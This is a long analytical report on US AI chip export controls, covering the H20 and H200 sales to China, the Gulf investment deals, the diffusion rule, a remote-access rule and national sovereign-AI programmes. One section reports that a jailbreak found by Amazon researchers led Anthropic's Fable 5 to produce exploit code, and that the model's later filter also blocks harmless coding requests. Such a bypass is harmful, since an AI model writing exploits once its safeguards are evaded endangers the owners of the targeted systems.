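On three occasions between October 2022 and April 2025, the US government cut off the best AI chips that Chinese companies could still buy. It then began to sell exceptions. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a restricted chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of a much stronger chip with a 25 per cent charge. Few of the stronger chips have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government limited imports.

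### From a ban to a 15 per cent share

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, it justified them by saying that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Officials were just as open about a second reason, preserving the American technological lead. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also describes the controls as an effort to sustain the American lead in advanced chips.

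The two reasons lead to different treatment of older chips. If the danger lies in what a chip can do, an older model stays dangerous for as long as it works. If the aim is a lead of fixed size, a supplier can sell last year's chip once its own companies have a better one, a policy Sullivan had ruled out.

Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below the controls' performance thresholds. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, which stopped sales of the first of these chips, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. The H20 had much less computing power than Nvidia's best chips but had fast memory, so it was better suited to running AI models than to training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

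The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences, the technology site Wccftech reported. John Moolenar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

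The government announced no new safeguards on the H20's Chinese users between April and August. Trump called the chip obsolete, which would be a reason to drop the restriction altogether rather than charge for exceptions. If the chip still posed a security risk, the payment did not reduce that risk.

The sums involved were small. Nvidia said later that August that the government had not published a regulation for collecting its share. In the following quarter the company sold only about $50 million of H20s, and 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 million. Beijing had meanwhile begun telling Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was in charge of the licences, had openly stated a commercial motive, saying on television that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial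 Times, senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and it helped turn them against the H20.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 per cent. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the time and had more than six times the H20's computing power.

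The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed such exports under a presumption of denial. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (roughly its speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, so the processing limit is just above the stronger of the two chips that the administration wanted to allow. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it and still face a presumption of denial.

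To qualify, an exporter must also certify that it meets a list of conditions.

| Condition | What the exporter must show | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | China receives no more than half the processing power that American customers have received in the same chip since its launch | Keep the American lead |
| Supply | The exports delay no American order and take no factory capacity from American customers | Protect American buyers |
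| End users | No military, intelligence or weapons user gets the chips, including over the internet | Prevent misuse |
| Customer screening | The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and secures its site, and the exporter lists foreign remote users from countries of concern | Prevent misuse |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory checks every shipment, by sampling if it wishes, inside the United States | Confirm the chip's specifications |

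A supplier worried about catastrophic misuse would care most about end users and customer screening, the conditions that BIS can check least. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that the safeguards are almost entirely unenforceable. As with other chip licences, officials can check little after delivery. The rule relies on firms such as Alibaba to report their own customers, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Egan and Sanders suggest that BIS require a way to verify each chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed. That would help against physical resale but not against remote use.

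Egan and Sanders doubt that an exporter could honestly meet the supply condition by certifying that chips for China took nothing from American customers. At the time, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced production was about three times what the company could make, and the main makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the year. The condition also does not cover allies, whose orders compete for the same factories.

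The cap was generous in practice. Egan and Sanders start from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total. They assume that American customers bought 85 per cent of them, or 1.7 million, so China could buy half that number, 850,000. Including AMD's chip raises the ceiling to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap also hardly changes over time, because American customers have largely stopped buying the H200. It limits China's purchases of a given chip relative to American purchases, and is not based on how much computing power would be dangerous.

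### Why the charge is a tariff

The simplest way to collect 25 per cent would have been to charge it as a fee for the export licence, but two laws stand in the way. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how they apply.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, bars any fee charged "in connection with" a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has read that ban broadly, applying it to taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods. The government may still charge exporters for services they use, but the charge has to match the service, and a charge set as a percentage of the goods' value usually does not.

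Tariffs apply to imports, and Congress has given the president wide power over imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes licence fees and duties. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different law, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties.

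TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally enter the United States and incur its tariff. But the January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and a chip sent straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The exporter therefore has to import the chip for the required testing, pay the tariff and then send it on, although a laboratory in Taiwan could have measured the chip's speed equally well.

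The tariff comes from the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government, so few importers pay it except those who plan to re-export. It also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. A company could not easily avoid the tariff by testing its chips in a foreign trade zone, where goods can be held duty-free, because BIS requires testing in the "customs territory" and American customs law treats those zones as outside it.

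These details suggest that the government designed the tariff to collect money on exports. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar possibility by considering whether the administration was "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse. The timing also fits, since Trump announced the 25 per cent share in early December, before the Commerce Secretary delivered the finding on 22 December that chip imports threatened national security.

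The administration can reply that a company could avoid the tariff by making chips for China in an American factory, which is what a tariff meant to reduce imports should encourage. Courts have also usually deferred to presidents on Section 232, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision may make them less likely to do so. No court has yet interpreted the ban on licence fees.

It may be a long time before a court rules on whether the government can sell exceptions to AI chip controls. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since winning could cost them their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. Congress could settle the question. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances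 out of committee* (2026). The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for two years.

### What reached China

Export licences are normally confidential, so for most of 2026 nobody outside the government and the companies knew how many BIS had granted. On 19 November Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026.

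That total is very close to the ceiling of about 890,000 that Egan and Sanders estimated in January. The match may be partly luck, because their figure was rough and the committee counted chips rather than computing power. Still, it suggests that the cap did more than the case-by-case review to determine the total.

About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The January rule bars military end users as the export regulations define them. The Pentagon's list is separate, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule, but they show that the two departments judged the same companies differently. The committee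 also found that Nvidia had proposed to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Shipments were slow to start. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was rejecting the H200. Chinese customs officers had reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter, and officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Beijing required each company to keep most of its American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, outside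 the mainland.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | H200s and similar chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | more than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
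| Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large Chinese companies had each received | about 10,000 |

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing, not Washington, was holding those chips back.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, since Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. Possible reasons include Beijing's import limits, the growing pressure in Congress and the stockpile in Hong Kong.

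Nvidia's sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated their number. The sales figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to its investors.

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

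The administration gave the UAE and Saudi Arabia access to chips in exchange for investment. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States when Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE had already announced a ten-year investment plan worth $1.4 trillion. The UAE and the United States also agreed on a very large AI data centre site in Abu Dhabi. Under a preliminary arrangement that Reuters reported, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

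The UAE promised that for this site it would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Unlike a general investment pledge, this ties the payment to the computing power received. The promise also affected when licences were granted. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first ones, for American companies in the UAE, came after the Emiratis had made firm plans for matching investment.

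In November 2025, during the visit that produced the nuclear framework, the Saudi crown prince raised his country's pledge to nearly $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and the Saudi state company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

These bargains included real security terms. G42 had agreed to cut its ties with Chinese technology suppliers before it gained access to American ones, and the UAE promised to prevent the chips from being passed on. A supplier concerned with safety would ask for both. But it would have no reason to hold back chips until the UAE invested in an American data centre, because that investment does nothing to protect the chips in Abu Dhabi. A buyer can therefore meet every security requirement and still not know when its chips will arrive, an uncertainty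 much like that over Saudi Arabia's nuclear deal, to which Trump added a condition about recognising Israel.

In March 2026 Reuters reported that American officials were considering a general rule of this kind. Foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule later that month. The rule might have let buyers offer either investment or security guarantees, whereas the Gulf deals required both.

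### Is the security claim negotiable?

Critics argue that the administration could not have believed its own security case if it was willing to drop a restriction for money. In the illustrative figures from the discussion of Brazil, a buyer's confidence that the supplier was motivated by safety fell from 70 per cent to 19 when the supplier took a fee for a waiver. Beijing's confidence was probably close to zero already, but other governments' opinions can still change. Washington needs their help with its controls and wants them as customers.

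The H20 deal fits the criticism well, since a payment was the only new term. The H200 arrangement fits it less well, because BIS added conditions as well as a charge, and some of the conditions deal with misuse. But Trump named the price five weeks before BIS published the conditions, and those that protect American buyers and the American lead are easier to enforce than those on misuse. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that Mast, a member of Trump's party, told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia's chips were sold freely.

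Not everything was for sale. By May BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to export, though some applications may still have been pending, and it had approved no general sale of Blackwell chips to China. A government can also charge for a sale that it would have allowed anyway, in which case buyers can't infer from the charge how dangerous it thinks the sale is. The deal's defenders could support this argument with a security assessment of the H200 that predates the deal, but the administration has not published one.

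A charge also changes the government's incentives. At $30,000 a chip, a 25 per cent tariff earns the Treasury $7,500 for each H200 sold to China. An official who rejects a suspicious buyer now gives up that revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much the money influenced an approval.

### Dependence, revenue and rare earths

Kessler defended the H200 sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the words of a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. The argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its software, which makes switching to Huawei harder, and that every sale Nvidia makes is one Huawei loses. Sacks and Lutnick had made much the same argument for the H20.

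The argument that H200 exports take sales from Huawei depends on Chinese chipmakers having unsold chips, and in 2026 they probably did not. The estimates of Chinese production that Egan and Sanders used assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts, limited Huawei's output. American companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips, nearly nine times the 390,000 H200-equivalents that Egan and Sanders expected from Chinese factories, so demand was large enough for both. An H200 sold to China in 2026 would mostly have added to Chinese companies' computing power.

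Beijing also did not want to remain dependent on American chips. According to the AsiaOne report on the stockpile, it wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and keep the H200 for training, where Chinese chips still could not match it. James concluded in August that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips had already taken over the home market. The three American cut-offs in thirty months help to explain why. In the earlier worked example, a 5 per cent annual risk of a cut-off was enough to favour a buyer building its own supply, and a buyer that had seen three would put the risk of another far higher.

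The Chinese market has not given up American chips, however. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the order is worth over $35 billion, about fifteen times the H200 generation's sales in its best quarter, and it came without a special licence arrangement. Unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Dependence on American chips thus lasted, but there is little sign that the paid exception sustained it.

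The exception also brought in little revenue. Trump said it would "benefit American taxpayers", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips comes to $600 million, and the actual revenue was probably lower because the tariff applies to the chips' value at import, not their final price. The US government spends $600 million in under an hour. If all 879,000 approved chips had been sold at $30,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $6.6 billion. The sales also mattered little to Nvidia, which had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the same quarter without counting any data-centre chips for China.

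The claim about rare earths is the hardest to test. China dominates the processing of these metals, which go into magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. In July, Lutnick said the return of the H20 was part of a deal on magnets. China broadened its controls in October, then suspended the new ones for a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month. Trump announced the H200 sales in December.

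Allowing H20 sales may therefore have helped to restore magnet supplies, which American factories badly needed. The case is weaker for the H200, because China had already suspended its new controls when Trump made the announcement, and it then kept most of the chips out. A supplier gains little from a concession that the other side declines, though Beijing may have valued the precedent or wanted the option of buying later. Egan and Sanders thought that Beijing's vague and shifting limits served to keep its bargaining position open before the next summit and to protect demand for Huawei's chips.

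Two critics, Egan and Sanders, had warned that China could gain enough computing power to train models equal to the best American ones. Licensed H200 sales have not had that effect, because Beijing has let in so few of the chips. If Beijing changes its mind and Nvidia resumes shipments, the approvals would allow several hundred thousand more chips to enter, and the main American safeguard against misuse would be the receiving companies' promises.

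### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a Chinese company to get permission before deploying a restricted model on computers abroad, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Foreigners could still use the model through a website or an app. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

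Beijing's draft can be tested for motive in the same way as Washington's controls. Restricting deployment abroad while leaving remote access open keeps the model on machines that a Chinese company controls. That helps prevent misuse, since the company can watch what users do and cut them off, but it also protects trade secrets and gives Beijing leverage over foreign customers. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, which there would be little point in restricting because anyone can download it. But it also promises simplified licensing for new open-source exports. A government worried mainly about misuse would probably be strictest with those, because nobody can monitor the users of open-source models.

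Foreign customers of Chinese AI now face the same question about Beijing that Brazil faced about Washington in 1975. They have less evidence to go on because the ministry has not yet granted, refused or sold any exceptions under a final list.

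## Allies' access to American AI chips and models

The United States has restricted friendly countries' access to its AI chips and models, as well as China's. It restricted friendly countries three times between January 2025 and November 2026, first by setting quotas on chips, then by cutting off access to two AI models, and then by requiring licences for chips going to five countries where it saw a high risk of resale to China.

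### The chip quotas of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier controls had covered China and countries through which chips might reach it. The new rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025), but exempted some buyers depending on their country.

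| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Almost unlimited |
| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore | A national quota |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A second-tier country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H200 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota, and a government could double it by signing a security arrangement with the United States. Companies that passed a security review could buy more.

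The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run a copy of the model. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey describe the restriction as the first of its kind (Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*).

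The rule's official purpose, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security measures. The White House also stated an economic aim. It put "economic strength" beside security in the title of its fact sheet on the rule, and wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails". American cloud companies that wanted a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, which kept the most powerful computers under American law and also kept the industry at home. But the rule did not help American chip sales, and Nvidia publicly attacked it.

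The quotas split the European Union, putting ten members in the first tier and the other seventeen in the second, although goods move freely between them. A company that bought chips for Germany would have needed American permission to move them to Poland. Canada's uranium embargo of 1977 had similarly tried to keep uranium out of one Euratom country. The day the quotas were released, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

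Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the press release, in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement.

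The quotas never kept chips from any foreign company, but the episode made American policy harder to predict. Biden's officials had reportedly consulted Trump's team before the release, so buyers had some reason to expect the rule to survive. After the withdrawal, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still counted as guidance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and this uncertainty lasted eighteen months.

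### Why Anthropic's models went dark for everyone

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic sold it to the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all use of both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation.

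A company can usually tell which country a request comes from, but not the user's citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's other models kept working.

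The letter did not explain the security concern, and the two sides later gave different accounts of it. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

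The jailbreak was real, but the evidence for an emergency is thin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its version of events, but it named the models that had matched Fable, several of them made by competitors, so others could check its claim. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. However, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to exaggerate the danger.

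On 26 June the department allowed Mythos back for a limited group of trusted partners, mostly American institutions. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after about eighteen days offline. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos had to wait longer. Fable now had a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

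### What the order was for

Nobody has produced evidence of a commercial aim. The order stopped an American company's sales, and Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for lifting it. The controls ended once Anthropic had blocked the technique, as they should have if the concern was safety. Keeping a leading American product off the market is also an unlikely way to pursue leadership in AI, although a Commerce Department spokesman did say that the department had kept America "the global leader in AI" (Fortune, 2026).

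Some people alleged that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). That evidence weakened within weeks, when the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

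The legal basis gave foreign customers little help in predicting what the government might do next. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to every foreigner. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer sued on 23 June.

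### Why a sincere safety order still worried allies

French President Emmanuel Macron agreed with much of the American reasoning. At the Group of Seven (G7) summit on 17 June, he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous such models could be (Newsday, 2026). But he also called the order "strictly nationalist" and said France would spend more on its own AI in case cooperation broke down. Helmut Schmidt responded similarly in 1977, when he largely accepted that the Americans were sincere but kept the Brazilian contract.

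Even an ally that believes a supplier wants only to prevent harm may not know when it will next lose access. The June order came without warning or published criteria, and no foreign customer could have avoided it by behaving well. A utility that lost Canadian uranium in 1977 had nearly two years of supply stockpiled, but customers lost Fable within hours because nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers.

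How often the government withdraws a model depends on how serious a flaw has to be before it acts. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the standard behind the order to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. If, for illustration, the government withdrew one new model in ten, a customer that adopts three new models a year would have about a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of at least one withdrawal. A supplier acting purely from caution could easily interrupt service more often than one that sells exceptions.

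The loss from this withdrawal was probably small. Most customers could go back to the model they had used a week earlier, and few would pay for a national alternative to avoid that inconvenience. Governments worried that a later order could cover every American model. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI had become infrastructure like electricity, and that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

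The European Commission said such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The blackout applied equally to everyone, but the partial return of Mythos favoured Americans. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron looked for a way at the summit to give allies access through "trusted partners". Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer countries to attach political conditions to such access. The think tank CEPA made the practical objection that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had taken a tool away from the people defending against them.

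### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule barring Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, a known gap in the chip controls. The rule took effect three days later, without prior public comment.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. That is only about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already served such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

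The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The concern had some basis, as American officials were investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed, which had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of those chips may have reached China.

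Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent do not need the licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sales. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Japanese or Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

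BIS gave only a security aim in its announcement, and the exemption can be defended on security grounds. American courts and officials can obtain an American company's records far more easily than a foreign company's, and the exempt companies still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Nothing published shows that the drafters meant to help American cloud companies, but the exemption does help them. If a safety-minded government would exempt its own companies half the time and a commercially minded one would do so 80 per cent of the time, a buyer that was 70 per cent confident of a safety motive would be 59 per cent confident after seeing the exemption.

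Two other facts make the security case harder to understand from abroad. First, the rule exempts computers that run recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Those systems are less dangerous than advanced general models, but they are a large business for the companies that rent out chips. Second, the same government had approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips, mostly H200s, to China. A Malaysian operator may reasonably ask why 760 such chips, rented out under its own supervision, are more dangerous. BIS could answer that the Chinese sales carried conditions, although officials can enforce few of them.

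Early reactions came mainly from export-control specialists. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen before. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable, and said that parts of the rule had surprised the industry. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

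The five countries could compare their treatment with that of the UAE. In July the Commerce Department had allowed the UAE government and some companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The department cited Emirati support for American military operations, promises to prevent diversion, and the matching investments in American data centres that were part of the earlier Gulf deals. Singapore and Malaysia can offer tighter customs checks, but they have reason to suspect checks alone will not be enough.

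| Measure | Notice to buyers | Commercial aim | What friendly buyers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Four months | Stated alongside security | Nothing, because it never took full effect |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | None | None known, though critics alleged punishment | Two models for about eighteen days |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Three days | None stated, but American-owned buyers gain an advantage | Licence-free chips in five countries |

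### National programmes before and after the cut-off

Most national programmes for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission, began before the June order, although many commentators treated the order as the start of a race. The table lists government announcements, so it shows plans more than finished data centres.

| Country or bloc | Start | Money | Computing capacity | Main foreign dependence |
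|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | March 2024 | About $1.25 billion | About 38,000 chips available to Indian users | Mostly Nvidia chips |
| Canada | April 2024 | C$2 billion over five years | A public supercomputer and subsidised access | American chips |
| Japan | November 2024 | About ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for AI and chips by 2030 | 6,128 H200s in its main public AI computer | Nvidia chips, IBM manufacturing technology |
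| Britain | January 2025 | More than £1 billion for public computing | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, and a twentyfold rise in public capacity by 2030 | Nvidia chips |
| EU | February 2025 | A target of €200 billion, much of it private | Four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| South Korea | 2025 | 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) in the 2026 budget | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised, 50,000 of them for public use | Nvidia chips |

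India, Canada and Japan had all committed money before the diffusion rule. Britain published its plan on the same day as the rule, so the plan cannot have been a response to it. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea were also in the first tier and faced no quotas. The EU announced its InvestAI programme four weeks after the rule placed its members in different tiers. The programme may have been a reaction to the rule, but there are other possible explanations, since American companies had announced very large data-centre plans in the same weeks.

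Even the European plan that best matches the alarm of June 2026 predates it. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package that targets about €422 billion in investment over ten years. One of its laws aims to triple European data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission has not said who will pay. According to Nolan, only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra said the Commission had weakened its buy-European plans under pressure from Washington. American leverage may therefore have both encouraged and held back European independence.

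The direct responses to the June order were mostly speeches and proposals. Macron promised more French money. The German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reported similar calls in Canada, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed steps towards European autonomy. According to Xinhua, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke in November of seven gigafactories, up from four or five, for about €30 billion. The order may have contributed to that increase, but nobody has shown that it did.

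European governments were likewise planning their own enrichment plants before the United States rationed nuclear fuel in 1974. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a closer precedent in satellite navigation. The United States let its allies use GPS freely but kept the ability to deny them the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, after decades of alliance and without ever having lost GPS. A government can decide to build its own system because a cut-off is possible, and an actual cut-off then mainly helps it justify the spending.

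### Running models at home

Independence in some parts of AI costs a country much less than in others, and the cheapest part is running models that someone else has trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a government can download a copy and run it on its own computers, where no foreign official can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a service for government and essential infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

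Such a service would cost $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year. By the build-or-buy calculation used earlier, if the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent, the service pays for itself when losing foreign models would cost the country at least $400 million. Most of the governments in the table could justify that expense.

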